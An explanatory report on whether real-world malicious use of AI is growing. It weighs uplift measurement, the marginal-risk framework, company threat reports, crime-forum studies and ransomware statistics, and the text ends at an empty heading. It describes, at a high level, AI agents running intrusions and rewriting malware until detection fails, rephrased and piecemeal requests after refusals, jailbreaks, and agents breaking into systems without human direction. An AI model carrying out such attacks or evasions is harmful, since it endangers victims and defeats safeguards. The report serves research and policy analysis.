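# Is real-world malicious use of AI growing substantially or still marginal?

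## What growth and uplift mean, and how they are measured

Malicious use of AI, or misuse, is the deliberate use of AI systems to harm others. It does not include harm that nobody intended. Fraudsters use AI to write messages and clone voices, hackers use it to find flaws in software, propagandists use it to write posts for fake accounts, and other offenders use it to make sexual images of real people, including children. All of these activities existed before modern AI, so knowing that an offender used AI is not enough to tell how much the AI mattered. Much of the disagreement about whether misuse is growing comes from this difficulty.

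People who investigate incidents tend to report substantial growth. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes individual criminals and a hacktivist attacking many victims in campaigns that would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that AI is accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote that hacking with AI, which he had called mostly science fiction a few years earlier, now appears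 more and more often.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI poses misuse risks. But they argue that the defences society built against human offenders also work against offenders with AI, and that there was "a striking dearth of knowledge" about how threat actors (the people and groups behind attacks) use it. They also point out that databases of AI incidents draw on news reports, and that journalists pick up some kinds of incident far more readily than others. Because of this selection effect, the known cases are not typical of all cases.

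The answer matters for policy. If AI adds a great deal of harm, and offenders need the strongest models to cause it, governments have a reason to restrict what AI companies release. If offenders mostly use AI to commit the same crimes as before, spending money on email filters, software repair and hospital networks may do more good. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan took his answer as support for restricting releases. They replied in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that such restrictions burden companies and the public because of the acts of a few, and gain a few months at most.

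### Use, uplift and harm

This dispute mixes together three quantities. The first is use, which is how many offenders work with AI or what share of offences involves it (its prevalence). The second is uplift, which is how much more an offender achieves with AI than the same offender would have without it. The third is the resulting harm.

Suppose investigators examine 100 fraud operations in each of two years. They find AI in 20 of them in the first year and 80 in the second, while total losses rise by 10%. It would be accurate to report either a fourfold increase in AI cases or a modest increase in losses.

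Neither figure gives the uplift, because both are compatible with very different uplifts. If an operation without AI does one unit of damage, an operation with AI does *u* units, and nothing else changes, total damage is 80 + 20*u* in the first year and 20 + 80*u* in the second. A 10% rise then requires *u* to be about 1.17, an uplift of 17%. If banks also tightened their checks, so that every operation in the second year did a fifth less damage than it otherwise would have, the same rise requires *u* to be about 1.71, an uplift of 71%. And if losses would have grown by 10% anyway, perhaps because more people had started to shop online, AI may have contributed nothing.

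Real data are harder to interpret than this example. The most able offenders may adopt AI first, in which case comparing operations with and without it partly measures their ability. A fixed sample of 100 also leaves out any growth in the number of operations, though one would expect a cheaper method to increase that number. The term "uplift" is ambiguous too. Anthropic uses it for both the boost to an offender's capability and the additional harm, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. But an offender can work faster without doing more harm, as when a burglar opens a safe in half the time and finds the same money in it.

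### The marginal-risk framework

The usual tool for separating these quantities comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper discusses open models, which anyone can download and run, and the fear that criminals would do so. Its central term is marginal risk, meaning the risk that such models add beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. Its six-step method is adapted from threat modelling in computer security.

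1. Name the threat. The analyst specifies who would attack, with what resources and by what method, since a lone hacker and a state agency will do different things with the same model.
2. Establish the existing risk, that is, how much of this harm occurs without the model.
3. List the existing defences, both technical (spam filters) and legal (laws against distributing abuse imagery).
4. Look for evidence of added risk. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds little. So does a phishing email that the filter would stop whoever wrote it.
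5. Judge how easily defenders can adapt, including by using AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases and reached opposite results. One was sexual images of real people made without their consent. The existing risk was already high, since people had long used Photoshop to make such images, and users of one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Open image models still increased the risk considerably. Once a model had been adapted to depict a specific person, people with no skill could generate pictures at will on an ordinary laptop or phone. Defending against this looked hard, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

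The researchers judged the added risk low for the automated search for software flaws. Attackers had for many years used "fuzzers", programs that feed software malformed input until something breaks, and defenders ran the same tools with better access to their own systems. The researchers also knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete when measured against the six steps. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. Under the framework, whoever claims an added risk must prove it, so where nobody has collected the data the verdict will be "not shown", which is easy to misread as "small". They also noted that the method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers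 that nobody has thought of yet.

### One experiment, two baselines

An experiment from late 2024 shows how much the baseline matters. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails, which lure the reader into clicking a link, to 101 people. They had recruited the participants around universities with a $5 gift card or donation, told them to expect marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. The first group received ordinary spam, edited until it got past email filters. The second received an email written by human experts, offering a place on a research project. For the third, an AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an individual email. The fourth received emails from the same tool, corrected by a human where necessary.

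| Email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

With AI, the click rate was four and a half times that of spam and the same as the experts'. The right comparison depends on the offender, because AI gets a spammer many more clicks but gets a skilled con artist no more than before.

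The tie with the experts is imprecise, though. Each group had about 25 people and 13 or 14 clicks, so a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction would be compatible with the data. The methods also differed, since the experts wrote a single email for their whole group. The result applies to 2024 models, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and today's models are far more capable. Studies from the year before had found that AI needed human help to match experts.

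The AI did lower the cost of phishing. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes per person to research and write to four targets manually. The AI tool did the same work for roughly four cents. They then estimated profits, assuming that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that clicks turn into money at about the same rate as in legitimate marketing (2.35% in the middle case). For an offender who could otherwise earn an average Russian wage, they estimated that expert phishing lost $2 an hour and AI phishing made about $95. They also estimated that AI increased profitability by up to 50 times for large audiences.

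The AI's cost advantage also depends heavily on the baseline. The calculation counts half an hour of expert time for every recipient, although all of them got the same email. If that half hour is spread over 25 people, the same formula gives the experts a profit of about $80 an hour, a little below the AI's. The cost advantage is therefore largest when the targets are too many and varied for a single message to work, and in that case it may well be very large. Nobody in the experiment lost any money, so it measured uplift in clicks and cost, and inferring harm from those measures relies on an assumption borrowed from marketing.

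### Do small gains add up?

The cost figures lead to the main objection to marginal-risk reasoning. If AI makes an offender's emails cheaper but no better, the offender can still send many more of them, and a fraud that used to lose money can become profitable. Such gains also compound. If each new model raised the damage by 5% over the one before, fifteen models would double it without any single large increase.

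Several critics have made versions of this argument against AI companies, some of which judge a new model by what it adds to the models already on the market. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of company policies, warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases accumulate unnoticed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A company can compare its model with a world without modern AI or with one that already contains the most dangerous models available, and company policies are inconsistent about which they mean. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also rejects the practice on moral grounds, arguing that what everyone else is doing is a poor excuse when lives are at stake.

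This is an objection to a baseline that moves with every release. It is a weaker objection to the 2024 framework, which lets the analyst choose the baseline, including technology from before AI. But it still limits what one can conclude from a finding that open models add little beyond closed ones, because that finding doesn't measure how much the two have added together.

Kapoor and Narayanan's closest reply is that defences accumulate too. In their Knight Institute essay of May 2026, they point out that fuzzers could find software flaws on a scale no human could match and were free for anyone to download, yet became a core tool of defence. The Knight Institute essay of 2025 makes a similar argument about phishing. It says that mail filters, browser warnings and staff training work regardless of who wrote the email, whereas a model asked for a persuasive message cannot tell whether it will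 be used for marketing or fraud. The phishing experiment supports the claim about models. Most refused to write a "phishing email", but most complied when the researchers asked for an "email".

The central question is whether defenders can keep up, and Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their view on this for cyberattacks. In May 2026 they noted that attackers, unlike businesses, can use AI without a slow process of organisational adoption, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They allowed that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence. In September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity, and that widespread attacks might soon be possible. They changed their view after AI agents broke into systems without any criminal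 directing them, so the change is more about what AI can do than about what offenders have done with it. Still, the low rating given in 2024 to the search for software flaws assumed that the balance would not shift dramatically as models improved, and that assumption no longer looks safe. Their recommendation is much the same as before, which is to strengthen the defenders.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the possible changes in that balance as "both significant and difficult to measure", and the same difficulty applies to fraud and propaganda. AI companies can read what offenders type into the companies' systems, so their reports are the most direct evidence of use, but they choose which cases to publish and cannot see what happens on other people's models. Outside researchers who watch crime forums, take apart malicious software or trace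 propaganda can find offenders whom the companies miss, though they often have to infer AI use from the traces it leaves. Victim counts are the closest measure of harm, but many victims never learn whether AI played a part. Officials can base their assessments on police and intelligence files that nobody else has, but they usually publish their conclusions without the underlying cases.

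## What AI companies report from their own platforms

An AI company's threat report describes misuse that its staff found and stopped on its own systems. An investigation often begins when automated filters flag suspicious requests, and sometimes when an outsider sends a tip. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group, and a Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Investigators then read what the account holders typed, look for connected accounts and search the internet for what they made with the AI. Once they have a case, they ban the accounts, adjust the filters to catch similar behaviour, and share technical traces with other companies and the authorities. The company publishes some of the cases in a report.

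Offenders can be surprisingly open with chatbots about who they are. Iranian propagandists who hid their location from Anthropic repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation with Claude. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), at least one scam worker in Cambodia asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

Most requests don't clearly reveal the user's intent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or fixing some code, that may be innocent or criminal depending on who is asking. The company's investigators therefore look for patterns in an account's behaviour. After ChatGPT refused one Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests, the developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code instead and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI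 could not see what the developer did with the code.

### Old methods, done faster

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks of offenders. It concluded that they were fitting AI into their existing ways of working and found no evidence that its models had given hackers new offensive capabilities. One Chinese-language group, whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in several languages and to fix its hacking tools. The emails were polite and adapted to local usage, but the group left implausible contact details in the signatures.

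OpenAI's 2026 reports describe a similar pattern. In February, the company wrote that offenders typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. The most automated case it reported was a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted men who clicked on an advertisement, and human scammers then took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate their messages. The scammers' own notes suggested that they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify these figures. It thought targeted advertising was a key reason people responded, even in this case.

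In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described AI as a supporting tool in an operation built around a fake think tank. The operators used ChatGPT to promote the think tank's website on social media, but they had copied most of the site's articles from elsewhere on the internet (34 of the 36 that OpenAI checked). In October the company wrote that two further operations, one Russian and one Iranian, closely resembled those "of the pre-AI age", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

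So OpenAI's assessment of scams and propaganda has hardly changed. Its October 2025 finding may still hold for hacking, but its reports of February, June, August and October 2026 contain no cases of malware or break-ins against which to check it.

Google's account has changed more. In January 2025 its analysts reported that state hackers were using Gemini, Google's model, to become more productive but had not developed new capabilities with it. In November 2025 they described malware that used AI while it ran. In May 2026 they reported an exploit for a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that they believed someone had developed with AI, and in September 2026 they reported autonomous hacking workflows. Google also owns Mandiant, a firm that companies hire after being hacked, so its analysts can find traces of AI in attacks that never involved Gemini.

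In 2024, Microsoft and Meta reached conclusions closer to OpenAI's. Microsoft found Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean hackers using language models for research, translation and coding, but saw no particularly new methods of attack. Meta concluded that AI had given the covert campaigns on its platforms only incremental gains. Both findings concern much weaker models than today's.

### The disputed espionage case

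Anthropic has made the boldest claims about hacking. In August 2025 it reported that a single criminal had used Claude Code, a version of its model that can run commands and write software on its own, to steal data from 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used the same tool to spy on about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work in this second case, while humans chose the targets and approved the main steps.

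*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later study by Anthropic staff, explains what set the espionage case apart. It reports that the group connected Claude to ordinary open-source tools for testing network security, and that the model ran the tools itself and decided what to try next. The group used 30 different techniques. Dozens of offenders whom the researchers rated as medium risk each used about as many, but the researchers gave this group the maximum risk score because of how it had chained the techniques together.

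Security researchers were sceptical. Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as the attackers' server addresses, that would have let others check its account. Few of the attacks had succeeded, the tools were well known, and Claude had made mistakes, including reporting stolen passwords that did not work.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. The lack of indicators is a serious problem because readers have to take the account on trust. The small number of successes limits the harm, but it is weak evidence about how much of the work AI did. The objection that the tools were well known matters least, since Anthropic's main claim was about who operated them. Mistakes do reduce the uplift, because somebody has to check the results. The percentage itself can also mislead, because choosing a target may take a person one minute and decide the value of the whole operation.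 A human who does 10% of the work may therefore contribute much more than 10% of what matters.

In September 2026, Anthropic published more detail, including a case of Russian-speaking hackers whom it links, in line with outside reporting, to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state espionage group. The hackers used AI to help build and run phishing campaigns, carry out parts of the intrusions under human direction, and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected their malware, AI agents rewrote it until the product no longer detected it. People chose the targets and intervened mainly to refine the automated workflows. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components, the development software for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity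 records from a North African government body.

Another case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The same affiliate collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Operators in such cases often gave the AI a general goal and let it work out the details, and they did not necessarily understand the systems they were stealing from.

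The third is a French-speaking activist who worked alone against European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist used AI agents to do reconnaissance and review code, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist then built a site where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

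The September report answers part of the criticism. Anthropic published indicators for several cases, so outsiders can check whether the intrusions took place. It also cites a Microsoft report of July 2026 that describes how the Russian hackers reached hotel guests through the hotels' Wi-Fi. But a server address cannot show whether a person or a model typed the commands, and neither can Microsoft's description of the method. The evidence for AI's share of the work is in Anthropic's own records. The attacks in the September report succeeded more often than those of November 2025, and the thefts were large, but the new cases do not confirm the earlier one.

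Anthropic largely agrees with its critics about how novel the attacks were. It writes that they relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and outdated software, and that the cost of the labour is what has changed. This slightly understates the novelty, since the activist used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. A Chinese-speaking group in Changsha also had AI agents searching for flaws around the clock. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though it is unclear how many were real.

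Anthropic also distinguishes how autonomous an attack was from how much harm it did. In several of the most serious thefts, a human directed every step. Automation let attackers carry out more attacks with fewer resources, but it did not necessarily make each one more harmful.

### Propaganda that few people see

Companies do have a common measure of reach for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion under false identities. Ben Nimmo, who now investigates such campaigns for OpenAI, published the Breakout Scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020. Its six categories describe how far content spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. The table counts the operations that OpenAI rated in its four 2026 reports and those that Anthropic rated in September.

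| Category | How far the content spread | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | Mainstream media | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | Amplification by prominent people | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | A policy response, violence or other concrete action | 0 | 0 |

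The ratings used to be lower. OpenAI described five operations in 2024, and none scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. The published ratings no longer match the claim in Johnson (2026), *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above 1 or 2.

A campaign can reach a high category with a small audience. OpenAI put a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites had published some of its articles, although its typical Facebook posts drew fewer than ten reactions. By contrast, Anthropic rated an operation of about 70 fake news sites, which it traced to a French advertising agency, at 2. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles attracted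 little visible interest.

The usual explanation, which Nimmo gave in a news report carried by Michigan Public (2024), is that AI helps propagandists produce and translate more material but does not solve their main problem, which is distribution. In one of OpenAI's cases from February 2026, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven posts with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X under different accounts. One post, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI took this as a sign that followers mattered more than the use of AI. The comparison does show that followers matter, but it cannot show what AI added over a human writer because all the posts were AI-written.

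The two operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) reached much further. The Russian one, the first that OpenAI rated Category Five, ran a front research centre in Latin America. Its operators said that in May 2026 they used a fake email address for Lima's education authority to tell schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned the controversial nationalist Stepan Bandera. Bot Mutiny reports that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. According to Johnson, a fake recording about a plan to cut off La Paz's water supply led the Bolivian government to issue a denial.

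AI seems to have contributed little to this success. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior, and that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

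The Iranian operation is better evidence of uplift. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors under seven invented names, and OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Bot Mutiny quotes Darren Linvill, a media researcher at Clemson University, as saying that AI had helped make the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. If he is right, AI can help with distribution after all, by getting foreign propaganda past editors. But the articles often drew few comments from readers.

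Low reach can also result from early detection. Anthropic often sees a campaign while its operators are still preparing it, and it stopped several before they had built an audience. Reach is also the wrong measure for some kinds of harm, such as silencing individual critics, which does not require an audience. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described a campaign in which one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments. The same user described officials harassing dissidents and their families, and claimed that some of those targeted had stopped posting. OpenAI could not verify this but wrote that such claims should not be taken lightly.

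### From cases to numbers

Threat reports mostly describe single cases, which cannot show how common misuse is. Guru and colleagues came closer to a count by examining 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared the users' requests with a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques. About 69% of the accounts had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

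The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the offender's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Requests typical of someone already inside a network became more common, while requests for help with phishing became rarer.

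Guru and colleagues conclude that more hackers are using AI and that their activities are becoming riskier. The percentages support the second claim better than the first. But suppose 33 of 100 accounts in the first half were at medium risk or higher. If better filters then blocked petty offenders so early that only 26 of the 67 low-risk accounts left enough of a record to study, the share would rise to 56% with no additional dangerous offenders. The example is extreme, but the researchers chose accounts for which they had enough detail, and they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score also adds its three parts together, so an offender with no known victim can still rate highly. It was designed to show defenders where to look and does not measure damage.

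The published cases are even less representative. Anthropic writes that those in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. More alarming cases each year therefore show that the most extreme misuse has become more extreme, which is important, but they reveal little about ordinary offenders. The reports also don't give the total amount of misuse, so OpenAI's 40 networks might be nearly all the organised misuse on its platform or a small part of it.

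A company also cannot see what offenders do elsewhere. ChatGPT refused when the Chinese law enforcement user asked it to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user also described police teams running Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, where no AI company can monitor them. A company can miss misuse on its own platform too. The activist who attacked European parties spent a month using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activist's traffic blended in with theirs.

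Commercial motives could also bias these reports in either direction. Reporting frightening misuse advertises the power of a company's models and the quality of its investigators, while reporting only old methods done faster reassures customers and regulators. OpenAI accompanied its cautious findings of October 2025 with an estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it. Anthropic reported that the only misuse of its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, in its September cases was one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Good safeguards may explain this, but a company that failed to detect misuse of those models would report the same thing.

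Companies sometimes have a direct stake in what they report. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one group of Chinese accounts that blamed AI data centres for high electricity prices and another that attacked American tariffs and technology policy. The second group appeared to be connected to a network on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Although OpenAI depends on AI data centres and was itself a target, it gave the activity the lowest rating on the scale and reported that most of the posts attracted little or no attention.

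## What outside researchers find in crime forums, cyberattacks and elections

Researchers outside the AI companies can observe some offenders the companies miss. Some read the forums where criminals trade tools and advice, some investigate computer break-ins, and others collect the fakes that circulate during elections. Most have found less change than the companies' most dramatic cases suggest, though much of their evidence predates the strongest models of 2026.

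### Crime forums

In 2023, sellers on hacking forums began to advertise WormGPT and similar products as chatbots without safety restrictions, often trained on hacking material. Security companies and the press treated these criminal chatbots as a serious new threat. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) checked what became of them by searching a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts for words related to AI. They found 97,895 threads begun between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025, and read 3,203 of them by hand.

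Most of the posts about criminal chatbots were requests for free access or speculation about the future of hacking. Hardly anyone described using one successfully. When one such product closed, its apparent developers wrote that anybody could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model ignore its restrictions. Jailbreaks became harder to find after late 2024 and usually stopped working within a week.

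Ordinary chatbots were more useful, mainly to people who could already program. They saved time on routine code, much of it for day jobs and hobbies. Beginners struggled because they couldn't tell which part of a program had broken or how to ask for a fix. They could more easily use the ready-made attack scripts that circulate on the forums, some for free. Compared with those scripts, AI-written code added little risk. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw.

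The researchers also had a language model sort all the threads. It labelled 244 as describing a change in how someone worked and 106, about 0.1%, as describing a barrier that AI had helped someone overcome. When the researchers read the threads, they found that almost all the specific labels were wrong, so they discarded them and based their conclusions on their own reading.

AI made more difference in frauds that already depended on automation. Forum members used it to fill fake blogs that earn advertising money, to run social media bots and to keep romance scams going. One seller offered AI-made nude images of any woman for a dollar each. But AI also reduced some of these people's income. Google's AI summaries drew readers away from the fake blogs, and some romance scammers complained that their potential victims now preferred chatbots.

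Hughes and colleagues extended the study to July 2026. From January, forum members took up Claude for coding in large numbers, much as legitimate programmers did. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful from it, and many people who finished a program could not make money from it. Use grew quickly, but the researchers saw little sign of more successful crime. The University of Edinburgh's summary of the study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, tells industry "don't panic yet". The researchers worried more about companies installing poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little skill.

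For *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a large dark web forum. They sorted the communities by the stage of fraud each deals with, then counted the posts and comments that contained any of 32 AI-related expressions.

| Subject of the communities | Posts and comments | Mentioning AI | Share |
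|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identities | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Attacks on bank accounts | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The researchers write that AI "saturates" the communities where members build up knowledge, a strong word for a share of 1%. But that share covers data going back to 2018, and monthly mentions rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release. If overall forum activity stayed constant, AI has featured in about 0.7% of all content since the release, compared with 0.3% over the whole period.

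The contrast between the stages is more convincing. If people in the last two communities had mentioned AI as often as the hackers did, there would have been about 180 mentions instead of eight. Bank fraudsters may say little about their methods in public, but that explanation works less well for the money launderers, whose posts drew more comments than any others. Still, a word count cannot show who used AI, and Sundriyal and colleagues could not tell whether the technology had reached a limit, was spreading slowly, or had users who did not talk about it.

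Both studies miss state hackers and organised gangs, who do not plan operations on forums that anyone can join, and the many smaller criminals who have moved to private channels on services such as Telegram. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI worked well, somebody would be selling guides and tools for it on the forums. That inference is reasonable for petty criminals, who sell each other almost everything, but weaker for a gang with a profitable method to protect. The data also end early, in January 2026 for Dread and in July for the other study. The forum findings are therefore compatible with Anthropic's cases of spies and extortionists who gave much of their work to AI agents.

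### Ransomware and other break-ins

*Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes leaked internal chats from BlackBasta, a ransomware group. Such groups lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. BlackBasta's members discussed using ChatGPT to write phishing emails, debug their tools and check stolen email addresses.

RUSI argues that AI has made some of these steps faster but has not changed the business, because gangs were never short of victims. When the Cl0p group used a single software flaw to steal data on more than a thousand victims, it apparently had trouble dealing with them all. On this view, a tool that finds more ways in adds little, but one that helps with the later steps could add more. Gangs often steal whole databases that they have neither the time nor the English to read, and a group called FulcrumSec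 has used a language model to search stolen data for material to use in negotiations. Anthropic's account of Russian hackers who used AI to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen files suggests that spies also struggle to read everything they steal.

The argument is persuasive for ransomware gangs, who can choose among many targets. It doesn't apply as well to a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry, or to someone who wants to do damage rather than make money.

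Incident responders such as Mandiant, which spent more than 500,000 hours investigating attacks in 2025, see a wider range of cases. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) wrote that the firm did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". Most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. Email phishing, where experiments have shown AI to be effective, fell from 14% of initial break-ins in 2024 to 6% in 2025, while phishing by phone rose to 11% (Mandiant, *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition*, 2026). Better email defences probably explain part of this shift, and the figures do not show how many of the callers used cloned voices.

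Attacks also became faster for reasons that had little to do with AI. In 2022, a group that broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand it over to another group. By 2025, the median was 22 seconds. Mandiant attributes this to direct cooperation between the groups, with the first installing the second's software during the break-in. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, reported that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to others in 2025, and presented this as a result of AI. Neither company's measurement isolates AI's contribution.

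CrowdStrike also reported an 89% rise in activity by "AI-enabled adversaries", but its announcement didn't define the term or give the underlying counts. If the term covers every attack by a group that uses AI, the figure can rise without any increase in attacks. Suppose ten groups each carry out ten attacks a year. If five of them use AI in the first year and nine in the second, attacks by AI-using groups rise from 50 to 90, an 80% increase, even though the total is still 100 and many of the attacks may not have involved AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* adds that the company's researchers found attackers using AI to improve existing methods, not to invent new ones.

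The telecommunications company Verizon reviews security incidents each year, and its 2026 review covered more than 31,000. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited software flaw, making flaws a more common way in than stolen passwords for the first time. Verizon presented this figure with the words "in an AI world" and wrote that attackers were using AI to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months. But it did not say that AI had found the flaws, or give the share of breaches in which attackers had used AI. The Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026) then went well beyond Verizon's finding by reporting that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had overtaken stolen credentials.

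According to TechTarget, fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions examined in Verizon's review involved uncommon techniques. This evidence came from Anthropic, and Guru and colleagues confirm that the review includes results from their study of banned accounts. It therefore cannot independently confirm what AI companies report. None of these figures shows how common AI use is in investigated attacks. Investigators would find this hard to measure, because a stolen file looks the same whether a person or a model wrote the script that copied it.

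### The market for alarming figures

Security companies sell protection, so they gain when customers are frightened. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper, attributed about 80% of some 2,800 ransomware attacks to criminals using AI. It was written by researchers from MIT's Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a company that sells AI-based tools for managing cyber risk. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper credited almost every major ransomware group with using AI and offered no adequate evidence. MIT Sloan took the paper down and said that its authors were revising it.

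Similar figures continued to appear. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) reported on a study of organisations that had suffered attacks, but victims can rarely tell how the attackers prepared. In October, CBS News published *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). A "link" to AI could mean anything from a corrected email to an attack that AI agents carried out themselves, so the 84% figure doesn't show how much AI helped the attackers.

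A warning can be true even if its publisher profits from it, and commercial interest can also lead a publisher to understate the threat. Mandiant sells security services but belongs to Google, which sells AI and has reason to avoid blaming it for crime. A figure's usefulness depends on whether its publisher explains what counted as an AI attack and how investigators recognised it.

### State hackers in 2026

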